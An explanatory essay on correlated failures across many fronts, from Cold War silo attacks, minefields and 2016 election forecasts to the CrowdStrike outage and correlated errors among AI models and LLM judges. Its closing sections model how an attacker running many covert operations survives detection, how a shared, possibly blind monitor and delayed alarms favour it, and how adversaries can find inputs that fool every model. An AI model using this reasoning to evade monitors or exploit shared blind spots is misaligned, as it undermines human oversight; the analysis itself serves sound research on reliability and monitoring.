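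Soviet documents later revealed a shared error much larger than any in the table. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of a Soviet defence official to compare American estimates with Soviet test results. American intelligence had put the typical miss of the newest Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 metres. The Soviet figure for the SS-19, the missile in Bunn and Tsipis's main example, was 350 to 430 metres, and its warheads yielded 400 kilotons rather than 550. With those numbers and the same assumed reliability of 75%, two warheads per silo would have destroyed only 33% to 44% of the silos.

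American analysts made this mistake, while Soviet planners were much less uncertain about accuracy because they had their own test results. But Podvig notes that the Soviet tests also fell short of the full distance. The correlation between fronts in a forecast therefore depends partly on what the forecaster knows.

Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, surveyed more than 40 published models of nuclear exchanges between the United States and the Soviet Union and judged that most estimates greatly exaggerated American losses, because they oversimplified and ignored major uncertainties. All of these figures, including the corrected ones, are calculations. The attack never happened, so nobody knows how bad fratricide (incoming warheads disabling one another) would have been or whether the United States would have launched its missiles before the warheads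 arrived.

### Two warheads from one missile

The 86% calculated for a pair of warheads also assumed that the two were independent. Davis, in *Probabilistic Dependencies in Combat Models*, an appendix to a National Academies report on naval technology, pointed out that this depends on whether they come from the same missile. A warhead usually failed to arrive because its missile had failed, in which case every other warhead on that missile failed too. Planners therefore often assumed *cross-targeting*, in which the two warheads aimed at a silo come from different missiles.

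Davis used a reliability of 0.85 and a 0.65 chance that a working warhead destroys its silo. Suppose that all the unreliability comes from missiles rather than from individual warheads. If both warheads ride on one missile, they destroy the silo only if the missile works and at least one of them succeeds:

0.85 × (1 − 0.35²) = 0.75

If they come from two missiles, each warhead independently succeeds with probability 0.85 × 0.65 = 0.55, and the silo survives only if both fail:

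1 − (1 − 0.85 × 0.65)² = 0.80

In an attack on 1,000 silos, cross-targeting, which aims warheads from two different missiles at each silo, destroys about 54 more silos with the same weapons. Each silo is a small contest that the attacker wins if either warhead succeeds. The second warhead is most useful when the first has failed, but two warheads on the same missile often fail together.

Cross-targeting spreads the shared failures over more silos but does not remove them. Suppose each missile carries six warheads. If they go to three silos in pairs, a missile failure leaves all three silos unharmed. With cross-targeting, the same failure means that six silos are each hit by at most one warhead instead of two. Hundreds of missiles are used in both cases, so their failures average out. The number of silos destroyed typically differs from its expected value by about 20 without cross-targeting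 and 16 with it. Cross-targeting does not protect against an error that every missile shares, such as a wrong estimate of accuracy.

It also doesn't prevent fratricide. In Davis's calculation, strong fratricide more than doubles the expected number of surviving missiles. The attacker can reduce the damage by waiting several minutes for the largest debris to fall before the second warhead arrives, but this gives the defender time to launch. With 75% reliability, at least a quarter of the American missiles would survive the first wave undamaged. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that if those missiles were launched before the second wave, and fratricide was light, the attack would destroy only 56% of the force.

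### Mines that stay where they are

The Navy's interest in dependence came from mine warfare. Ships entering a minefield face related risks, though analysts were tempted to treat the risks as separate and multiply the ships' chances together. As Davis explained, the mines stay in the same positions from one ship to the next. If the first ship gets through, that is evidence of a gap in the field, and the ships behind it may follow the same path. Whoever laid the mines may also have arranged them in a pattern.

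Suppose ten ships follow one route, and each has a 0.8 chance of getting through. With probability 0.7 the route is almost clear, and each ship gets through with probability 0.98. With probability 0.3 it crosses a dense part of the field, and each ship gets through with probability 0.38. (For simplicity, the explosions do not clear the route for later ships.)

| | Independent ships | Ships on one route |
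|---|---|---|
| Average number that get through | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that exactly 8 get through | 30% | 1% |
| Chance that all 10 get through | 11% | 57% |
| Chance that at least 6 get through | 97% | 74% |

The most likely number of surviving ships is the average, eight, if each ship's fate is independent. When the ships share a route, the number of survivors clusters at ten and around four, so a commander who plans to lose two ships is preparing for something that almost never happens. If the mission needs six ships, sharing a route raises the risk of failure from 3% to 26%.

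The analyst Timothy Horrigan had shown that many realistic minefields produce distributions of losses with several peaks. Davis thought military analysts often made the same mistake by multiplying planning factors together without asking whether they were independent. The mistake is easy to make because a calculation that assumes independence fits in a spreadsheet and people have poor intuitions about probability. Even analysts with detailed simulations often looked only at the average result, which cannot reveal a second peak. Davis's argument is about how to model combat, and the appendix has no record of losses in actual minefields, so it doesn't show how far apart the peaks usually are.

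### The 2016 presidential forecasts

An American presidential election is a contest on many fronts. Almost every state awards all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win outright. Before Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton in 2016, several forecasters used polls to estimate her chance of winning. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018), in *An Evaluation of the 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, found that these estimates ranged from 71% to over 99%.

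According to Votamatic (2016), a forecasting website run by the political scientist Drew Linzer, the most likely outcome in every poll-based model was that Clinton would win the same set of states, worth 323 electoral votes. But the forecasters disagreed about how wrong the polls might be. FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's news site, gave Clinton the lowest chance of winning, and the Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, gave her the highest.

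Two days before the vote, *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016) explained the Princeton method. Wang first combined the polls in each state, so that random sampling errors largely cancelled out across the country. He then calculated how far all the polls would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie. Clinton would lose if the polls shared an error in her favour larger than that. Finally, he guessed the typical size of the shared error, which he modelled with a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with extra weight on extreme values.

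On election morning, Wang (2016), in *Final Projections 2016*, put Clinton's lead by this measure at 2.2 percentage points. Applying the method to that lead with different shared errors gives these odds:

| Typical shared error (points) | Clinton's odds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 96% |
| 1.1 | 93% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 69% |

The assumed size of the polling error shared across states can explain almost the whole range of published forecasts for the 2016 presidential election. The Princeton Election Consortium (2016) said afterward that it had assumed a shared error of less than one percentage point, whereas FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four. With an error of four points, the Consortium's method gives Clinton nearly the same chance of winning as FiveThirtyEight's 71%.

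Wang had therefore allowed for an error shared across states, but he made it too small. He had reason to assume a small error, since over the previous six presidential elections this measure of the lead had missed by only 0.6 points on average. In the final projection he raised the assumed error to 1.1 points, which gave Clinton a 93% chance of winning. The day after the election, Wang (2016) wrote in *Looking ahead* that the original estimate had been too small by a factor of five.

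FiveThirtyEight estimated its uncertainty from presidential polls going back to 1972, and named correlated polling errors as the main reason it gave Trump a higher chance. It also allowed for the unusually large number of voters who had not committed to either candidate, about 12% in the final national polls compared with 3% in 2012. Comparing its forecast with Princeton's therefore does not isolate the effect of correlation.

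Other forecasters made the mistake in a less obvious place. In *Election forecasting updating error*, Gelman (2016) admitted that a forecast he had updated with a colleague was overconfident. Their model included correlations between errors in different states, but when they added estimates from early-voting tallies, they treated the errors in those estimates as independent. Because the tallies agreed with the polls, this wrongly pushed the forecast close to 100%.

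### Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin

Three states that had voted Democratic in six straight presidential elections decided the result. Kennedy and colleagues found that the final polls overstated Clinton's margin by an average of 3.5 points in Michigan, 4.2 in Pennsylvania and 6.5 in Wisconsin. Trump won all three states by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 21.1% chance of winning Michigan, 23.0% for Pennsylvania and 16.5% for Wisconsin. Arnold Barnett's *Epic Fail?*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, multiplies these to get a 1 in 125 chance that Trump would win all three. But multiplying them treats the states as independent, which FiveThirtyEight did not assume, and Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had voted the same way in 10 of the previous 12 elections. Using such patterns, Barnett estimated the chance at roughly 1 in 9.

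The same correlation made Trump less likely to win at least one of the three states. His chance would have been 49% if the states were independent, but Barnett estimated it at about one in three. Any one of them would have been enough, because Trump won 260 electoral votes elsewhere. Correlation still helped him overall because he also needed states such as Florida and North Carolina, where FiveThirtyEight had Clinton slightly ahead, and a shared polling error could give him those states along with one of the three.

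Kennedy and colleagues identified one likely cause of the shared error. College graduates are more willing to answer surveys, and in 2016 they favoured Clinton. A pollster can correct for this by giving more weight to respondents with less education, but only 18% of the final polls in Michigan, 27% in Wisconsin and 33% in Pennsylvania did so. A poll in New Hampshire had Clinton 11 points ahead. When its director added the correction after the election, the poll showed a tie. Clinton won the state by 0.4 points.

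The same flaw had done little harm in 2012, when the most and the least educated voters both leaned towards Barack Obama, so polling too many of one group made up for polling too few of the other. Forecasters could not have detected it from a past record of small errors. Late decisions also contributed, since many voters who made up their minds in the last week chose Trump, and no weighting could have corrected for that.

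The polling error varied across the country. Polls in Colorado and Nevada overstated Trump's support, and the national polls missed by only 1.3 points on average. Most of the damage to the forecasts came from an error that similar states shared. Assuming a single nationwide error, as Wang did, is a simplification, but it would still have produced a sensible forecast of the overall result if the assumed error had been large enough.

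Trump's victory is evidence against the most confident forecasts, but it cannot show that 71% was right. His win was 29 times as likely under a 71% forecast for Clinton as under a 99% one, but only about four times as likely as under Wang's final 93%. A forecaster who had given Clinton 30% would have looked better than all of these forecasters, perhaps without a sound basis for the number. Counting the states separately adds less evidence than it seems to, because if their polls share an error, one election is close to a single trial of that error. Even FiveThirtyEight's record going back to 1972 contained only 11 elections.

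### Too little correlation in the extremes

Four years later, in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*, Gelman (2020) criticised FiveThirtyEight itself for assuming too little correlation between states, especially in its most extreme scenarios. Gelman, who had helped to build a rival forecast for *The Economist*, examined 40,000 simulations that the site had published of the contest between Trump and Joe Biden. He looked at what happened when Trump won a state that he was almost certain to lose.

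| If Trump had an upset win in | His odds in | With the upset | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Pennsylvania | 39% | 13% |
| New Jersey | Alaska | 58% | 80% |
| Washington | Mississippi | 31% | 90% |

Alaska and Mississippi are strongly Republican. Gelman argued that if Trump won New Jersey, the most likely explanation would be a large national swing or a large polling error, and either would make him safer in Alaska. But in the simulations where he won New Jersey, his chances in Alaska fell. Across all the simulations, his vote shares in Washington and Mississippi had a correlation of −0.42. The two states are very different, but Gelman argued that a forecaster should ask where the uncertainty comes from, and that the main sources would move both states in the same direction.

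The simulated vote shares in Pennsylvania and New Jersey had a correlation of 0.43 overall, but the connection largely disappeared in simulations with extreme results. A correlation mostly reflects ordinary results because they are much more common. A model can therefore have reasonable correlations overall and still treat the extreme state results in a landslide as unrelated.

Low correlations can also distort the odds in individual states. If errors in different states mostly cancel out, the national result becomes too predictable. A forecaster who wants realistic national uncertainty then has to make each state's error larger. Gelman suspected this was why FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 2% chance in Alabama, which he thought too high.

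Silver replied that the site had estimated its correlations from detailed data, and that the criticisms were "more debatable than wrong". His reply has some merit. Polling errors in 2016 went in different directions in different states, as Gelman acknowledged, and one of his readers suggested that a result as extreme as Trump winning California might well have a cause specific to that state. But this hardly explains why winning New Jersey should hurt Trump in Alaska. Actual results do little to settle such disputes, because the two models would differ most in elections that almost never happen.

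## How far copies of a program, and different AI models, fail together

Pollsters in Wisconsin and Michigan missed in the same direction in 2016 because they worked in similar ways. Computers that run copies of one program are much more closely linked, because every copy has the same flaws. If each computer counts as a front, a flaw in the program is a shared factor that can decide every front at once.

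### One faulty file

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent customers of Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers, a small file describing new attack techniques. Windows computers that received the file crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, a study based on internet measurements, found downtime at 759 American hospitals. More than half of the nearly 1,100 affected services had no clear link to patient care.

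CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch that had been in the program since February. One part of Falcon was written to use 21 inputs, but another part supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because every file until then allowed any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. The July file required a particular value there. When the program tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of its list into other memory and crashed Windows.

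CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because they also accepted anything in the 21st field. Five months of running smoothly on millions of computers was weak evidence that the program was sound, because every machine had repeated the same test and none had checked for a specific value in that field.

Falcon also runs on Linux and macOS, but those versions do not use the faulty file, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that they kept working. The company had not released the file in stages, but it now sends each new file to a small group of machines first and waits before sending it to more. A staged release leaves the same flaw in every copy, but it can reveal the flaw on a few machines before the others receive the file. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of the Windows machines were back online.

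### One scheme behind many locks

A flaw can also lie in the mathematics that many different programs use. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two AI companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public.

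American security agencies also said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). But the National Security Agency told the operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. It called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). The companies have not published their methods, so outsiders cannot yet judge how practical an attack would be.

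A bank and a hospital may use encryption software written by different programmers, with no code in common. If both programs correctly implement the same scheme, they share its weaknesses. Rewriting the software would not remove those weaknesses, though it would have helped with Falcon. Still, a weak scheme may not necessarily fail on every front at once, because an attacker may have to do a lot of separate work to break each key.

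The replacements for the weak schemes rest on different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect them. But if everyone adopts the replacements, they too become a shared factor. CBS News reported that Anthropic had just announced a method that quantum computers could use even against some of the newer encryption, though such threats remain largely hypothetical. The joint statement describes that work as unrelated. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that the real test of readiness is how easily an organisation can change algorithms. The change is slow even for well-funded companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their transitions forward by several years and still expect them to last into the first half of 2027.

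### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers have long tried to guard against flaws in a single program by having several teams write it separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why this calculation is usually too hopeful. In their model, some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Given the input, the programs fail independently, so two of them both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all the inputs gives

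chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The input is the shared factor here, so whenever θ differs between inputs, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose that 99% of inputs never cause any program to fail, and that each program fails with probability 0.1 on the other 1%. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, as before. But both fail on 0.01 × 0.1², or one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. This can happen because the teams found the same inputs difficult, even if they didn't copy from each other or make the same mistake.

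John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 random acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

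The versions were good. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs more than one version failed, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed together. The published counts allow a comparison with independent failures:

| Failures per million inputs | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version, on average | about 700 | about 700 |
| Two versions together, on average | 13 | 0.4 |
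| A majority of three versions, on average | 37 | about 1 |

The correlation between the failures of two versions was only about 0.02. But because failures were so rare, this made a vote among three versions fail more than 30 times as often as it would have if the failures had been independent. The vote still failed about 19 times less often than a single version.

Several students had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer on a computer with limited precision. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs, as expected from Eckhardt and Lee's model. The experiment used students and one fairly small problem, so the figure of 0.02 is weak evidence about other software.

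Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study the same problem for programs that learn from data. In their analysis, each input has its own probability of making a newly trained model fail. Training several models on separate data reduces the chance that all of them fail on that input, but they are still more likely to fail together on hard inputs than on easy ones. Models trained on the same data can also fail together because of what the data lack. Suppose a lender trains a model on 1,000 past applicants, and one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group of unusual but creditworthy people. The chance that the data include nobody from that group is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. In that case, every model trained on the data may reject the whole group, and retraining from a different random start would add no information about it. The lender would need about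 4.6 times as much data to reduce that chance to 1%.

### Copies of one AI model

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually add some randomness to their answers, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Researchers measure how far models fail together by giving them the same test and calculating the correlation between their errors. This is the outcome correlation if each question is treated as a separate contest and each model's answer as a front.

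Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet against each other on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question offered one true and one false answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the effective number of independent copies was about 1.4. The market's final price favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone.

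The effective number of independent copies stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 whether there were 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies, close to the ceiling of 1/0.70 (about 1.43). In other families of small models, the correlation between copies ranged from 0.61 to 0.83.

These figures depend on how much randomness the copies use. With little randomness the correlation was 0.85, and with none, identical copies would give identical answers to identical prompts. The correlation of 0.70 therefore already reflects some random variation in the copies' answers.

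Begin and colleagues also looked for the stage of training that makes copies agree. Developers usually finish a model by training it on pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred. The researchers compared versions of the same models from just before and just after this *preference training*. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their correlations and error rates.

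| Model | Error correlation before | After | Both copies wrong before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 25% | 29% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 20% | 18% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters (Princeton) | 0.18 | 0.64 | 25% | 32% |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their number is a rough measure of its size.) Preference training raised the correlation in every comparison. The Princeton comparison is the least informative, because before preference training that model was right only 54% of the time, and copies that are mostly guessing will not make the same errors. In the largest model, two copies were wrong together slightly less often after preference training, even though their errors had become much more correlated, because accuracy rose by ten percentage points.

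### Models from different companies

Models from different companies often fail on the same questions, which limits how much safer a mixed group is than a group of copies. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between the errors of models from four different families. Ten agents with that correlation have an effective number of 2.2, which is better than 1.4 but far from ten.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested larger models on a different task and reached almost the same figure. The nine models came from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors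 was 0.39, and the effective number of judges was 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the effective number above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Kohli calculated that this would have happened on less than one item if their errors had been independent. A vote among the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

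Ambiguous items explain some of the correlation, but not most of it. When people disagree about an answer, nine sensible models might all depart from the majority without making an error. But Kohli found that the effective number rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on a separate test in which models chose the better of two answers and the panel was right 93% of the time.

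*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two much larger collections of answers, both from public leaderboards, to compare more than 350 models. It measures how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the other it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs. Part of this agreement would occur without any link between the models' training, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

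Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which an applicant needs only one success. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Applying to 20 firms therefore gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances. Some of those rejected everywhere were presumably a poor match for the job, so not all of their rejections were errors.

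Correlations are higher still in forecasting. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The events had already happened, and some models had probably seen the outcomes during training, so Spiro removed the questions on which all three were suspiciously confident and correct. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

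Spiro compares these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on human forecasters. The comparison is less striking than it looks, because the method defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. An event that nobody could have foreseen also pushes all the errors in the same direction. Unforeseeable events cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the combined forecast of Metaculus users was much more accurate than any model's on the same questions.

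### Where diversity helped

Diversity works best when the alternatives find different inputs hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed this in 1989 by extending Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams write with different methods, A and B:

chance that both fail = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than independent ones. In the earlier example, if a different 1% of inputs were hard for each method, the two would never fail together. Falcon on Linux and Falcon on Windows came close to this on 19 July 2024, when the file that crashed the Windows version had no effect on the Linux one.

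AI models from different companies are much more alike. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93, which implies a higher average correlation than in the full panel. Buyers who pick the strongest model from every company may therefore get less diversity than they would expect from the list of names.

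Other ways of making models differ had mixed results:

| Change | Error correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies play different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert | 0.60 to 0.44 | 70% to 73%, within the margin of error |
| Ten copies use different amounts of randomness | 0.60 to 0.45 | falls by 4 points |
| All nine judges use more randomness | 0.39 to 0.39 | 72% to 72% |
| All nine judges reason step by step | 0.39 to 0.46 | 72% to 69% |

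The first two rows come from Begin and colleagues and the last two from Kohli. Kohli also changed the wording of the instructions, with almost no effect. This is compatible with the benefit of varied roles, because Kohli gave all nine judges the same new instructions, while Begin and colleagues gave each copy a different role. Kohli's result shows that the correlation was not specific to one prompt, but it doesn't show whether giving each judge a different prompt would have made them more independent.

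Lower correlation doesn't help if it comes only from extra mistakes. At a very high level of randomness, the correlation between Llama copies fell to 0.21, but their accuracy fell to 62%. The copies shared fewer errors partly because they were making new ones. Varied roles look better because accuracy didn't fall, though the effective number rose only from 1.57 to 2.05.

Choosing models by how differently they work may be more promising than choosing them by company. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, including several from 2026. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller each pair's texts became when compressed together rather than separately, since texts that share many patterns compress well together. They then tested the same models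 on ten unrelated benchmarks and counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answer beyond what chance would explain.

Pairs of models with less similar text patterns failed together less often on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for the models' abilities and for similarity in what their answers meant. The rank correlation was −0.22, so the measure explains only a small part of the differences between pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, joint failure averaged 0.17 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.09 for the least similar fifth, which is still above chance. Differences in meaning alone had almost no effect. Nobody has yet tested whether a panel chosen using this measure does better.

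Another approach is to keep the same models and combine their answers better. If two judges nearly always make the same mistakes, their agreement should count for little more than one vote. Kohli tried two standard methods of weighting the judges, neither of which accounts for the correlations between them. They closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. One of them, which estimates reliability from how often judges agree, did worse than a plain majority on the main test. Judges who share an error can look reliable under that method. A third method, which used the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another.

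In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan estimate how the judges' labels depend on one another as well as how reliable the judges are. Their method beat the standard methods on three real datasets. They also proved that when judges share hidden influences, methods that assume independence can remain worse than the best possible method, however many judges take part.

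The panel's 2.2 effective votes describe a plain average and set no limit on what a better rule could extract from the same answers, so Kohli goes too far in arguing that no weighting could do much with them. The items that all nine models got wrong do set a limit, because no weighting can choose a correct answer that none of the models gave. No weighted vote could therefore have been right on more than 94.9% of Kohli's items. The panel was far below that limit, mostly because it is hard to tell which of several disagreeing models is right.

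### From test questions to fronts

An AI error of the kind that tests measure loses a front only if the opponent can exploit it and troops, locks or human guards do not make up for it. These other influences make outcomes on different fronts less correlated than the AI systems' errors. In the normal model, suppose AI judgement accounts for a quarter of the variance of luck on each front, with a latent correlation of 0.4 between models, and everything else is independent. The latent correlation between fronts is then 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. That is much lower than the correlations between models, but with very many fronts it still reduces the chance that a side with p = 0.6 wins overall from near certainty to 79%.

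The tests also gave every model the same question. In a real conflict, copies of a model may face different problems on different fronts, so they may not fail together. Suppose a company protects 101 networks with copies of one model, and every copy falls for the same 30% of an attacker's possible tricks. If the attacker picks one trick at random and uses it everywhere, it captures all the networks with probability 0.3 and otherwise none. If it picks a different trick for each network, it captures about 30 of them and almost never a majority. The correlation between failures is 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second, because it depends on how similar the problems are, which the attacker partly controls.

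Even when their results are highly correlated, models from different companies often succeed or fail separately. In Kohli's test, all nine models were right on 29% of items and all nine were wrong on 5%. On the remaining two thirds, some were right and others wrong.

Most of the models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Begin and colleagues used mainly models with seven to nine billion parameters, and Spiro's three forecasters date from around 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be more alike, since Kim and colleagues found more correlation among more accurate models. If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 17% of questions, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 58% of the time. If their error rate falls to 5% and the correlation doubles to 0.8, both are wrong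 on only 4% of questions, but when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 81% of the time.

These averages come from questions that nobody chose to defeat the whole group, but an adversary would look for questions that do. Someone who picked a random item from Kohli's test would have a 5.1% chance of fooling all nine models, while someone who knew which 51 items fool all nine could do it every time. An attacker who didn't know them, but could check the results privately, would need about 20 random tries on average to find one. In a real attack the tries may not be private, and if a defender notices one, every copy could be shut down.

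In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, where θ is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, the tests measure the average of θ² over ordinary inputs, while an attacker looks for the input with the largest θ. The average correlation can be low even when every program fails on a few inputs. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, the average correlation was 0.02, yet eight of the 27 programs failed on some inputs. A defender who measured only the average could be badly overconfident.

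There is little direct evidence on how well an adversary could find such inputs. Begin and colleagues warned that correlated agents have predictable blind spots. They added malicious agents to their markets, but these agents were told to bet against the truth and did not search for questions that the honest agents would get wrong. When the malicious agents also followed a rule against trading once the price strongly favoured one answer, they declined about 45% of their trades. With this rule, accuracy rose from 58% to 75% in the market with nine malicious agents and one honest agent. Overturning a confident price was expensive, which gave the market some protection. An attacker who finds a software flaw has no such price to overturn, and can often reuse the flaw with little extra effort.

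## When detection on one front decides the others

An attacker who reuses one trick on many fronts gives the defenders many chances to notice it. If one defender notices and warns the rest, the attacker may lose everywhere, even on fronts where nothing had gone wrong. The outcomes are correlated because the result on one front causes the results on the others, so the fronts need not share anything in advance. This differs from the example of the army's radio code, which the enemy either had or had not broken before the fighting began.

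### One alarm for every front

Suppose an attacker runs n covert operations, each of them a front, and defenders detect each one independently with chance d. Any detection sets off an alarm that ends them all. The attacker survives only if every operation escapes notice, so

chance of survival = (1 − d)^n

If each operation has a detection risk of d = 2%, and one detection raises an alarm that ends them all, the attacker survives 82% of the time with 10 operations, 36% with 50 and 13% with 100. If each detection ended only one operation, an attacker with 100 of them would expect to keep 98. With the alarm, a 90% chance of keeping all 100 requires a detection risk of about 0.1% per operation.

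Each operation is detected independently here, but one detection ends them all, so the correlation between their outcomes is 1. The shared alarm also lowers the chance of success on each front as fronts are added, because any new front could set it off. An army with a shared radio code has the same chance on each front however many fronts it fights on.

Suppose the attacker needs to win a majority of fronts, and would win each with probability 0.6 if no alarm stopped it first. Adding fronts would raise its chance of winning a majority if there were no alarms, but it also makes an alarm more likely, so there is a best number of fronts for the attacker.

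| Fronts | Chance of a majority if no alarm | Chance of no alarm | Overall odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Five fronts is the best choice, but barely better than one. With 101 fronts, a side that would almost certainly have won an open fight almost certainly loses.

### A monitor that may be blind

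The defenders may all rely on the same monitoring program, and nobody may know how good it is. Suppose that with probability 0.3 the monitor is blind to this kind of attack, and that otherwise it catches each operation with chance 5%. The average detection rate is 0.7 × 5% = 3.5%. The attacker's chance of survival is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95^n

| Operations | Independent detection at 3.5% | Shared monitor |
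|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 72% |
| 50 | 17% | 35% |
| 100 | 3% | 30% |

A defender who tested single operations would measure a 3.5% detection rate whether detections were independent or depended on a shared monitor. Over 100 operations, however, the attacker is about ten times as likely to survive under the shared monitor. Further operations barely reduce its chance of survival, which never falls below 30%, the probability that the monitor is blind.

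Uncertainty about a shared monitor always helps an attacker who runs more than one operation. If D is the monitor's unknown detection rate, the chance that all n operations survive is the average of (1 − D)^n. This function curves upward, so its average is higher than its value at the average D. The effect matters even if the monitor isn't blind. If D were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7%, its average would still be 3.5%, and all 100 of an attacker's operations would survive 14% of the time.

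Correlation hurts the attacker when it comes from the alarm, because a detection on one front then has consequences on the others, but helps when it comes from the common monitor, because detections on different fronts then tend to happen together.

### Late alarms and helpless defenders

An alarm takes time to spread. Suppose the attacker carries out one operation a day for 100 days, and a detection stops all work, including the detected operation, only after a delay of L days. Detections in the last L days come too late to stop any operation, so the attacker completes everything with probability (1 − d)^(100 − L). At d = 2%, a delay of 50 days raises that probability from 13% to 36%, and a delay of 90 days raises it to 82%.

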